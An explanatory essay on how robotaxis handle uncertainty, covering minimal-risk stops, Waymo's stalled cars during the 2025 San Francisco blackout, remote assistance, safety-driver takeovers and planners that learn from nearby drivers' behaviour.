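Keeping strictly to the speed limit doesn't necessarily alarm other drivers. In a simulator study by Stange (2020), automated cars slowed to exactly 80 km/h by the time they reached the speed limit sign, while human-driven cars were still doing 85 or 90 km/h 125 metres past it. In this and other motorway situations, participants rated encounters with the automated cars as safe as those with human drivers. However, these ratings are weak evidence about crashes.

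### Why do the cars stop when they are unsure?

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the safe state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists slowing down, pulling over, stopping and switching on the hazard lights as the usual ways to reach it. The reasoning is that a car that moves less has fewer ways to crash. Stopping also requires little understanding of the scene, which is useful when the software has just lost a camera or can't interpret what is in front of it.

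Tandon and colleagues point out that this assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. On a city street it usually can. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph, but 114 metres from 65 mph. If a lorry on a freeway swerves out of the lane 80 metres before a stopped robotaxi, the driver behind the lorry will hit the robotaxi at about 45 mph unless there is room to swerve as well.

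Where the car stops matters as much as whether it stops. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and couldn't move out of the way. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Tandon and colleagues collected these cases because stopping had caused trouble, so their list can't show how often stopping prevents a crash.

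A stopped machine can also confuse people about what it will do next. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport cleaning robot that met two groups of pedestrians and stopped in the middle of their path. If it had kept moving, it would probably have cleared their path before they reached it. Instead, they had to walk around it, some to the left and some to the right, without knowing why it had stopped or who it had stopped for.

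Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in a live lane while it waits for remote help, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. He has a good point, because a Level 4 car is supposed to reach safety without anyone's help.

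### What happened at the dark traffic lights in San Francisco?

Many Waymo cars paused in live traffic lanes during the power cut on 20 December 2025, when they also delayed fire crews and an ambulance. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California must. But in some cases a car sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits until someone answers (Waymo (2026)). This caution is understandable because a light that appears dark may be a working one that the cameras have misread, and the cross traffic may have a green light. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real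 world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early in its deployment and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

The first lights went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. Around 3 p.m. Waymo started bringing some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and the remote assistants fell behind. At about 5:55 Waymo suspended its service and began parking its cars or calling them back faster.

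Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and made 1,593 long stops, or about one for every four crossings. The ratio for stops at dark lights alone is lower, because the count includes cars stuck in traffic jams or behind other vehicles. SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but they seem to have counted stops as cars, since the 829 cars in the affected area averaged about two long stops each.

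The length of time the cars blocked traffic would be a more useful figure, but Waymo's representatives declined to give it at a city hearing in March 2026, according to SFCTA. They said that about 70 people were available at a time to help the whole fleet (CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). With around 3,000 cars, that is one person for every 43 cars.

CBS News also reported that the cars had lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Lost connections can't be the main explanation for the backlog of requests, because a car with no connection couldn't have sent one.

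### How does a short wait become a long one?

As an invented example, suppose 400 robotaxis share ten remote assistants. Each request takes 30 seconds to answer, so together the assistants can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request every 40 minutes, or ten a minute across the fleet, and hardly any car has to wait.

In a power cut, each moving car asks once every ten minutes. Forty requests now arrive in the first minute, and half of them go unanswered. If $Q$ is the number of cars waiting and $t$ is the time in minutes, the queue changes like this:

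$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\frac{400-Q}{10}-20$$

The first term is the rate of new requests, which come only from cars still moving. The second is the rate of answers.

| Minutes after the power cut | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 3.9 minutes |
| 10 | 126 | 6.3 minutes |
| 20 | 173 | 8.6 minutes |
| 30 | 190 | 9.5 minutes |

The queue levels off at 200 cars, half the fleet. It stops growing only because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. The cars send requests four times as often as usual, but the wait rises from almost nothing to ten minutes because requests have passed the assistants' capacity. Halving the number of requests or doubling the number of assistants would cut the typical wait to a minute or less.

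Real queues can be worse than this because some cars block others, as Smith noticed in pictures of robotaxis during the power cut. Answering the second car in a line doesn't help while the first is still waiting, so assistants who take requests in the order they arrive may waste much of their time. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting requests had made the delays longer.

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars send fewer requests when they reach dark traffic lights there. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an internal alert. Billy Riggs, the San Francisco professor, argued after the hearing that less human involvement would make the cars safer. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness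 during crises* (2026).

Either approach would have shortened the December queue, but asking fewer questions is probably better when traffic lights are out. A company can't easily keep hundreds of extra people ready for a rare emergency, and an earthquake could cut the cars' connection as well as the power. A car that can't reach anyone must be able to cross the intersection by itself, or at least get out of the lane.

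The blackout setting does not address other causes of gridlock. Waymo cars were involved in traffic jams during the city's 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and Mayor Lurie then asked for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026)).

### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

People may pull out in front of a robotaxi more readily if they know it will always brake for them. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this with 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. A test car approached at 40 km/h, and each participant lowered a hand at the last moment when pulling out in front of it still seemed safe. In some runs the car had a fake lidar on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, but a professional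 driver drove it the same way in every run.

Participants accepted significantly smaller gaps in front of the car when it was labelled as self-driving, and they cut in closer after overtaking it. These results show the effect of the label, not of cautious driving. Participants also responded to the gaps by lowering a hand, which takes less nerve than pulling out. Still, they evidently expected a car they believed was self-driving to keep them safe.

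Simulator studies have had mixed results on whether people take advantage of cautious automated cars. *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019) found that people in a hurry were more willing to merge in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers, and attributed this partly to the cars' defensive programming. But in a 60-person trial by TRL, a British transport research company, most participants didn't exploit cautious, law-abiding cars, and only a few felt bolder about pulling out.

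Making the cars bolder doesn't necessarily help traffic either. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* put drivers in a simulator with automated cars of different styles and used their choices to model traffic at a T-junction. Drivers on the side road had the longest delays when a large share of the traffic was very defensive automated cars, and also when the automated cars were less defensive and easy to recognise. Perhaps people hold back when they recognise an automated car and expect it not to give way.

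### Why did Waymo make its cars more assertive?

By 2025 Waymo had decided that its cars were too timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive", and that it couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco otherwise. Cars that are too passive become disruptive, he said. His example was a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. A driver isn't supposed to cross the line or obstruct traffic. A human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

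Some passengers were pleased, including the woman who had been stuck behind the furniture delivery. She had stopped taking Waymos downtown, but now finds that they drive there as well as an Uber driver, or better. Other people complained. A driver saw two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel, and a pedestrian said one began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a 2026 CNN investigation also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

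These complaints don't all count against assertive driving. The U-turn had no obvious benefit to traffic, and the software may have missed the sign. The pedestrian's complaint is more relevant, because a planner that gives less weight to other people's comfort will set off sooner and pass them more closely. Engineers can lower the penalty for crossing an empty oncoming lane without reducing the space the car leaves around pedestrians.

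### Does strict driving explain the low crash rates?

Strict driving probably explains part of Waymo's low crash rates. A car that rarely speeds and always waits for a clear gap avoids some of the crashes that careless people have. But Waymo's cars also watch in every direction and never get drunk or tired, and the crash rates don't separate the effect of these advantages from the effect of strict driving.

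Waymo's crash figures offer a rough test of the change to a bolder style. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, Waymo was reporting 91 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers would have. By June 2026 the figure was 95 percent. It should have fallen if the new style had made the cars much more dangerous. This is only weak reassurance, because both figures include years of driving with older software, and serious crashes are rare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Baron that Waymo changes its software so often that its past statistics don't necessarily predict how the cars will do in future.

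There is also little evidence that strict driving causes crashes. In the insurance institute's data, Waymo's cars were rear-ended less often per mile than cars driven by humans. That average mostly covers ordinary driving, so it could hide a higher risk where custom and law differ most, such as at a busy four-way stop. Waymo could check by comparing how often drivers behind its cars had to brake hard at the same intersections with its older and newer software.

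## How do people make up for the car's mistakes?

If a robotaxi pulls out round a delivery van at the wrong moment, the oncoming driver usually brakes. If it stops behind the van and stays there, other drivers go round it, a remote assistant may suggest a path, and as a last resort a police officer may get in and drive it away. Test cars also carry a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel to take over when necessary. These people have different views of the scene and very different amounts of time to act.

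### Who can act in time?

Other road users can see which way the robotaxi is moving and whether its brake lights or indicators are on, but not what it will do next. Suppose it pulls out of a side street and blocks the lane 30 metres in front of a driver doing 25 mph. An attentive driver who brakes firmly has just enough room to stop. A driver who looks up from a phone and reacts one second later hits the robotaxi at about 22 mph. Pedestrians can stop within a step and cyclists can swerve through a narrow gap, but both are much more likely than drivers to be hurt if they misjudge the robotaxi's movements.

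A safety driver has to watch the road and also judge whether the software has detected a hazard. Suppose a test car doing 45 mph approaches a stopped lorry. To stop gently, at 3 m/s², it should start braking 67 metres away. If it brakes firmly, at 6 m/s², it can still stop from 34 metres away. The car covers the distance between those two points in 1.7 seconds. A safety driver who waits until the first point to see whether the car brakes, and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, has 0.2 seconds to spare. Safety drivers therefore often have to take over before they know whether the car would have braked in time.

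Remote assistants watch video from the car's cameras and usually take a few seconds to answer a request. A car doing 25 mph travels 56 metres in five seconds, so the assistants can help a car that has stopped or slowed down, but they can't prevent an imminent crash.

Police officers and firefighters can take in the whole scene and talk to the people in it, but they first have to reach the car and get control of it, which can take many minutes.

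### Why do people catch mistakes that the software misses?

People know things about a scene that the car's sensors can't measure. A driver who hears shouting near a fire engine knows to stop, even if they haven't noticed a hose. Drivers can also recognise a robotaxi by the sensors on its roof and leave it more room if it hesitates.

Landolfi and Dragan start from the claim that when an autonomous car makes a mistake, the human drivers around it are often behaving correctly. They support this with examples and simulations, not a count of real cases. But it is plausible, because people and software often fail for different reasons. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, cites an analysis of 1,183 crashes of human-driven vehicles from the early 1990s. Drivers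 failing to notice something caused about 44 percent of these crashes, bad decisions caused 23 percent, and alcohol, drowsiness or illness caused 14 percent. A robotaxi might fail because its training examples didn't include a van lying on its side. That has nothing to do with whether an oncoming driver is drowsy, so the car and the driver are unlikely to fail at the same moment.

A collision of this kind needs both failures. Its probability is the chance that the car makes the mistake, multiplied by the chance that the other driver then fails to avoid it. Suppose the robotaxi wrongly pulls out once in every 1,000 times it passes a stopped van, and that an oncoming driver fails to avoid it in one of every 50 such cases:

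$$\text{Clear day: }\;0.001\times 0.02=0.00002$$

$$\text{Thick fog: }\;0.001\times 1=0.001$$

On a clear day there is one collision for every 50,000 vans. In fog so thick that neither the car nor the driver can detect the other in time, there is one for every 1,000, and the driver no longer helps. If even a tenth of the car's mistakes happened in such fog and the rest on clear days, collisions would be nearly six times as common as if all the mistakes happened on clear days.

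Khan and colleagues list fog, heavy rain and slippery roads as hazards for both human drivers and automated systems. Low sun, by contrast, dazzles only those who face it. An oncoming driver has the sun behind them and can probably still see the robotaxi, but a safety driver faces the same glare as the car's forward cameras.

People can also misjudge a situation in the same way as the software. In Google's 2016 crash, the test driver expected the bus to give way, and the software had predicted the same. Other automated cars may be an even worse backup, because cars with the same software can repeat each other's mistakes. In Phoenix, a second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup minutes after the first.

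How well people compensate also depends on how much they trust the car. A safety driver who has watched the car drive well for weeks has less reason to stay alert. In the Dutch road test, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car labelled as self-driving. That test and the simulator studies measured gaps, merging and people's sense of safety, but not how often people made up for an automated car's mistakes.

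### What do safety drivers' takeovers show?

Khan and colleagues analysed 14,778 of the disengagement reports that companies filed in California for 2022 and 2023. The human driver took over in 86 percent of these cases, and the automation switched itself off in the rest.

Companies told safety drivers to take over if they had any doubt, and many did so purely as a precaution, so they didn't necessarily prevent more than 12,000 crashes. In an earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise, test cars in California had 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes between September 2014 and November 2018, or about 1,300 disengagements per crash. Some of those takeovers must have prevented a crash, but we can't tell which from the reports.

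The companies also count takeovers differently. Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and leaves out cases where the simulation shows nothing bad. It filed fewer than 400 reports in the two years, compared with more than 9,000 from Apple, which was then testing its own automated cars. Waymo's smaller number is probably closer to a count of useful interventions, but it depends on how accurate the simulation is and what the company considers bad.

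The explanations are thin as well. The 14,778 reports contain only 542 different descriptions of what went wrong, about 4 percent of the total, so companies used each wording 27 times on average. Khan and colleagues sorted these descriptions by the part of the system that had failed:

| Cause given for the disengagement | Share of reports with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
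| Perception | 17% |
| Hardware, software or system performance | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Maps and the car's own position | 9% |
| Something outside the system | 1% |

Prediction failures come first in the table largely because of Apple. It filed 73 percent of all the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023, and its share of the prediction failures works out at about 97 percent. Motional, a robotaxi company, blamed hardware, software or system performance in at least nine in ten of its reports. The table is therefore a poor guide to how robotaxis fail. The reports do show that test drivers took over thousands of times before the software handed control back, for reasons involving every stage from perception to control.

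### What can a remote assistant do?

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. Most said their software keeps control of the vehicle, requests help when it meets something ambiguous, and checks any suggestion against its sensor data before acting on it. Aurora's assistants may advise its driverless trucks but not drive them. If nobody answers, the truck is meant to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

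Only Waymo said how many assistants it has. According to its letter, which Markey's office published, about 70 are on duty at any time, roughly half in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A specialist team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing. Waymo wrote that assistants respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the software usually resolves the problem before their answer arrives.

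Tesla's assistants have more direct control. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the company had used it only in training. Driving a stuck car remotely can clear a street sooner than sending someone to fetch it, but it makes any delay in the connection more dangerous. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. A car going 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not give Markey a figure for its delay.

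The connection matters less for assistants who only give advice. Waymo's signal typically takes 150 milliseconds one way between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines. Over a round trip, the difference adds only about a fifth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, though Markey's office treats the longer delay as a safety risk. If a car needed an answer to avoid a crash, one from Arizona would probably also come too late.

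Wrong answers are a bigger problem. The companies all told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice. It can when sensor data conflicts with the advice, such as when a cyclist is in the suggested path. But the car requests help because its software is uncertain, so it may have no reliable way to check the answer. This is probably why a Waymo car in Austin accepted an assistant's mistaken answer about a school bus.

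That assistant was in Michigan, so keeping all the work in the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence, since Waymo requires only a local licence in the Philippines. Wanting assistants to know American traffic law is reasonable, and Waymo says it trains them in it.

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was not relevant to judging its software. The second claim is reasonable, because a request to check for litter is very different from a request for help getting past a fire engine. Waymo could solve this by publishing the number of requests of each type.

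The number of assistants doesn't show how often the cars get help either. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could answer 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week in February, so that would be enough for one answer every three miles, though the real rate must be lower.

Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 percent by 2026. That suggests its cars now get around such obstacles better, but it doesn't show that they need less help overall, because other requests may have increased. Tesla has told California's regulator that its cars rely on remote guidance less often than Waymo's, according to Thubron in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*. Neither company has published the numbers needed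 to check this.

### Who moves a car that is stuck?

Waymo has its own roadside team and local towing partners. It also uses gig workers from DoorDash, a delivery company, to close doors passengers leave open, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). These paid helpers may be far away when a car gets stuck, and police officers or firefighters then have to move it, as they did in Austin and Dallas.

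TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis* describes at least six such cases that reporters had found by March 2026. In one, in August 2025, a roadside fire blocked Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol was turning traffic round. A Waymo employee said on a call that "our car is not able to turn around" and asked for an officer to drive it away and for help with the passenger's onward travel. According to Blasting News, an officer drove the car to a car park about half an hour after the call.

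Unlike the human drivers there, the Waymo car could not follow the officers' instructions and leave, even with remote assistance. Six cases are few for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week, but they are only the ones reporters found. Waymo declined to say how often this happens.

### What does this help cost?

When people prevent crashes, they also make the car's faults harder to find. Suppose a fleet wrongly pulls out in front of other drivers 500 times a year, and those drivers avoid a crash 49 times out of 50. The fleet would average ten crashes a year. If a faulty update raised the number of mistakes to 750, it would average 15. But even without the update, chance would produce 15 or more crashes in about one year in twelve, so engineers who looked only at crashes could easily miss the fault. The rise from 500 mistakes to 750 would be obvious if they counted mistakes instead.

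A crash rate also depends on the drivers nearby. If a company moved its cars from streets full of alert drivers to streets with more drunk or drowsy ones, the cars could crash more often without making any more mistakes.

People who never agreed to help also take on work and risk. Safety drivers and remote assistants are paid, and passengers choose to get in, but a cyclist who has to brake for a robotaxi has made no such choice and may fall. A driver who brakes for one may be hit from behind by another vehicle while the robotaxi drives on undamaged. The company may have to report such a crash, but it can do so only if it finds out about it.

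Cities also bear part of the cost. According to SFCTA, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed at the March 2026 hearing that the company relied too much on first responders to remove disabled cars. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues on the website of Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, that first responders are "effectively subsidizing" the development and operation of automated vehicles. Waymo says it has trained more than 30,000 first responders worldwide. If each spent an hour in training, that would add up to about 15 years of full-time work for one person, and their departments probably paid for much of that time. Learning to deal with a new kind of vehicle is a normal part of emergency work, but a city could reasonably charge a company whose cars its officers keep having to move.

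### Don't human drivers rely on other people too?

Human drivers also depend on others to make up for their mistakes, so it would be unfair to count rescues only against robotaxis. Thubron reports that Tesla made a related argument to California's regulator, saying that remote support from its paid staff is a safeguard and not a crutch.

Robotaxis also make up for human mistakes. Waymo's cars have so few injury crashes at intersections that they almost certainly brake often for people who run a red light or turn across their path. A cyclist who has to stop for one Waymo car may later avoid a crash because another Waymo car stops in time.

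This comparison has limits, because a company can do more about its cars' mistakes than a driver can about a moment's inattention. The company has recordings that can help it find and repair a fault. It could also use them to measure how much each side relies on the other, by counting how often other people brake hard or swerve because of its cars, and how often its cars do so because of other people. It would need the same counts for human drivers on the same streets, and could collect some of that data from the traffic its cars record.

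## Can a car correct its mistakes by watching the drivers around it?

Other drivers can make up for a robotaxi's mistake by braking, and the way they drive could also help it avoid mistakes. If three cars ahead all move left at the same spot, that is a reason for a robotaxi to move left there too, even if its own software has detected nothing in the lane.

Landolfi and Dragan turned this reasoning into a planner. They argue that nearby drivers are often right when the car is wrong, so those drivers' behaviour carries information the car lacks. One driver may swerve because of a wasp in the car, but when several swerve at the same place, the cause is more likely to be something on the road. The planner therefore copies what drivers do in common, and gives it more weight the more closely they agree.

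A car that watches other drivers doesn't have to detect its own mistake to correct it. Software that has left a van off its list of objects may register no uncertainty, and then nothing prompts it to ask a remote assistant for help. Landolfi and Dragan's planner compares the car with its neighbours at every step, whether or not the software has registered a problem.

### How does the planner measure agreement?

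The planner looks for the controls with the highest value of this score:

$$R_c=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\theta^{\top}\phi(x^t,u^t)-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{d\left(\mu_{i,j},\,\psi_i(x^0,x^1)\right)}{\sigma_{i,j}^{2}}$$

The first sum is the ordinary driving score from the delivery van example. Everything after the minus sign is a penalty for driving differently from cars that behave alike. Each of the $k$ features $\psi_i$ measures one aspect of how a car moves from one time step to the next, such as the distance it covers, its sideways shift or its change of heading. The planner sorts the other cars into $M$ groups. For feature $i$ in group $j$, $\mu_{i,j}$ is the average and $\sigma_{i,j}^2$ is the sample variance, which is small when the cars in the group move similarly.

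The term $\psi_i(x^0,x^1)$ is the same feature computed for the first step of the car's own plan, the only step the car carries out before planning again. The function $d$ measures how far that value is from the group's average, and $\beta$ sets how much the whole penalty counts against the driving score.

Landolfi and Dragan used three groups: cars that passed through the robot car's current position at any time, cars now in its lane, and all cars now nearby on the road. Including past movements lets the robot car swerve at the right place. By the time it reaches a stopped van, the cars ahead have gone round the van and are driving straight again, so their current movements don't show it where to swerve.

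Suppose the robotaxi has failed to detect the delivery van. Driving straight on scores 50 and pulling out scores 39, so the ordinary planner would drive into the van. Three cars have just gone round it. As a share of the largest sideways shift the planner expects in one step, they moved by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.8 and the sample variance is 0.01. If $d$ is the absolute difference and $\beta$ is 1, the penalty for driving straight on is:

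$$\frac{|0.8-0|}{0.01}=80$$

The total for driving straight on falls from 50 to −30. Pulling out with a shift of 0.8 matches the average, so its score stays at 39. The robotaxi therefore goes round a van it hasn't detected.

If the three cars had instead shifted by −0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the average would be 0.1 and the variance 0.73. The penalty for driving straight on would then be only about 0.14 points, and the robotaxi would keep to its plan.

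The variance also determines what the car copies. In one test, the surrounding cars all drove at the same speed but changed lanes in different ways. The robot car sped up towards their speed without copying their lane changes.

### What happened in simulation?

Landolfi and Dragan tested the ordinary planner and the cohesive one in the same four scenes. In the first, the human drivers swerved round a stalled car that the robot car couldn't detect. The robot car crashed into the stalled car when it used the ordinary planner, but swerved where the others had when it used the cohesive one. In the ambulance scene, the car with the cohesive planner moved to the right lane with everyone else, although it had no rule about ambulances. The car with the ordinary planner treated the cars around it only as obstacles and didn't yield.

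On a road where everyone drove slightly above the speed limit, the cohesive car sped up but stayed slower than the others, because its score still rewarded keeping to the limit. Several experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) wanted automated cars to adapt to local customs, but some warned against copying unsafe habits.

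Cohesion failed in the last scene. Three cars in the robot car's lane left the highway, and it followed them down the exit although its fastest route was straight on.

Nobody had programmed a manoeuvre for any of these scenes, and the settings were the same in all of them. That is fairly good evidence that one simple penalty can compensate for faults with unrelated causes. We can infer little about how often the penalty would help in real traffic, because Landolfi and Dragan chose the scenes and decided what the human drivers would do.

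They also checked that the car doesn't follow other cars when their driving shows no consistent pattern. When the other cars drove erratically, the cohesive car took almost the same path as the ordinary one. They then added random noise to the other cars' paths in the stalled-car scene. With some noise, the car still swerved, but with the most noise, the variance was so high that it drove into the stalled car.

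In the van example, the robotaxi avoids the van only if the penalty for driving straight on exceeds 11 points, the difference between 50 and 39. If the three cars shift by 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the variance is 0.09 and the penalty is only about eight points, so the robotaxi hits the van even though all three drivers went round it. Landolfi and Dragan reduce this problem with features that capture only the direction of movement, so that drivers who move the same way by different amounts still count as agreeing.

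### Would people want to ride in such a car?

Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of both cars in all four scenes and asked, among other things, how safe, embarrassed or frustrated they would feel as a passenger. Judging by the statistics, there were 12 participants. The participants rated the cohesive car safer overall, and most preferred it, but in the exit scene they rated it no safer than the ordinary car.

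Many participants mentioned that the cohesive car hadn't crashed, so Landolfi and Dragan ran a second survey without the stalled car. The second survey's statistics also imply 12 participants. 83 percent would rather ride in the cohesive car and 91 percent would rather share the road with it, which fits 10 and 11 of the 12. One participant wanted to share the road with the cohesive car but ride in the ordinary one.

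Ten out of 12 is weak evidence, because even if the participants were a random sample, the share of the public that prefers the cohesive car could be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The result also depends on the mix of scenes. People in the second survey saw cohesion help twice and fail once, but a real car might pass hundreds of exits for every ambulance. Passengers whose taxi regularly left the freeway by mistake would probably be less forgiving.

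### What stands in the way of using it on a real car?

The simulator left out much of what makes driving hard. Its cars were point masses that couldn't skid, and the robot car was given the exact position and movement of every other car. Real tracking errors would add to the variance, making drivers seem to agree less than they do. The planner also looked only a short way ahead.

Landolfi and Dragan chose $\beta$ by hand to produce visible changes in the car's path. Raising it makes the car miss fewer useful swerves but copy more coincidences. They leave a better way of choosing it to future work.

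A more serious problem with the formula itself is that the penalty grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Suppose only two cars go round the van, with shifts of 0.80 and 0.81. The variance is 0.00005, so the penalty for driving straight on is about 16,100 points, or 16 times the penalty for a collision. If an oncoming car were in the gap, the robotaxi would pull out and hit it, even though it had detected that car correctly. Engineers could prevent this by capping the penalty well below the collision penalty or by adding a constant to the variance. A constant of 0.01 would reduce the penalty in this example to about 80 points.

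The formula also doesn't account for the number of drivers. Ten cars with a variance of 0.01 get no more weight than two with the same variance, although ten are much less likely to agree by chance. With only one car, the sample variance is undefined.

Chance agreement also becomes more likely as engineers add features. Suppose the planner has five features and three groups, which makes 15 combinations, and each has a 5 percent chance of close agreement by coincidence. If these chances were independent, the planner would find something to copy about 54 percent of the time. Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge that with enough features "there will always be something to follow".

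Cohesion also works only when there are other drivers nearby to follow. On an empty road, a cohesive car drives exactly like an ordinary autonomous car. Landolfi and Dragan suggest that the Tesla on Autopilot that hit a truck in 2016 would have been safe if it had followed the other drivers who were avoiding the truck. That could have worked only if other cars had passed the truck shortly before, within range of the Tesla's cameras or radar.

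### Could the car work out why the others swerved?

A car could instead treat a swerve as evidence of a hidden cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stretch of road in 100 has an obstacle the robotaxi hasn't detected. Drivers swerve 90 percent of the time if there is an obstacle and 2 percent of the time if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an obstacle after one car has swerved:

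$$P(\text{obstacle}\mid\text{swerve})=\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9+0.99\times 0.02}\approx 0.31$$

A second swerve multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.02 again, which raises the probability to 95 percent. This assumes that the two drivers react independently. If the second driver copied the first, the second swerve would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 31 percent.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability, or prior. One stretch in 100 is probably far too many for an ordinary road:

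| Cars that swerve | Prior of 1 in 100 | Prior of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 95% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |

Pulling out can be the better choice even when an obstacle is unlikely. With the scores from the van example, it is better than driving straight on once the probability of an obstacle is above about 1.1 percent. One swerve is therefore enough to justify pulling out with the higher prior, and two with the lower one.

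Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, used this method to locate pedestrians whom another car was hiding from view. Their software divides the road into a grid and calculates the probability that each square is occupied. For a square $m_i$ and a driver's action $a$, the rule is:

$$p(m_i\mid a)=\frac{p(a\mid m_i)\,p(m_i)}{p(a)}$$

The term $p(a\mid m_i)$, the driver model, gives the probability of each action when the square is occupied and when it is empty. To build it, Afolabi and colleagues had five people each spend about an hour in a driving simulator, approaching a crossing where a pedestrian appeared from behind a bus stop in half of the trials. The software grouped the drivers' speed and acceleration over the last half second, and their distance from the crossing, into ten typical patterns.

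The method averaged 0.17 on a measure of mismatch between the map and reality (lower is better), compared with 1.09 for an ordinary map. But the task was easier in the simulator than it would be on a real street. Afolabi and colleagues asked the drivers to hold a steady speed, so a driver who braked had almost certainly reacted to the pedestrian. On a street, drivers also brake for traffic lights, parking spaces and queues.

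They also tried a simpler version on video from real streets. It estimated where a hidden pedestrian was from what one visible driver was doing. A uniform guess gave the pedestrian's true position a score of 0.064, and higher is better:

| What the driver was doing | Score for the pedestrian's true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
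| Moving fast | 0.002 |

The method did four times as well as guessing when the driver had stopped, but about 30 times worse when the driver was moving fast. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the worse result partly to having few examples of steady driving near hidden pedestrians, and point out that people can infer little about hidden obstacles from a steady speed anyway.

The bad scores for moving drivers show a danger in the method. A driver who hasn't noticed a pedestrian keeps going, and the software can treat that as evidence that the road is clear. In the swerve example, seeing one car drive straight on lowers the estimated probability of an obstacle from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which is below the level at which the robotaxi would pull out. Engineers could let other drivers' reactions make the car more cautious but never less. The car then couldn't use another driver's movement as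 a sign that it was safe to go, so some of the method's benefit would be lost.

### What can several drivers show together?

Afolabi and colleagues' software used only the closest driver ahead, but Itkina, Mun and colleagues combined several drivers in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021). Their software uses each visible driver's last second of movement to produce possible maps of the area in front of that driver, each with a probability. It produces more than one map because a driver at a steady speed might be on an open road or in moving traffic. For one such driver, the software gave these two possibilities almost equal probability.

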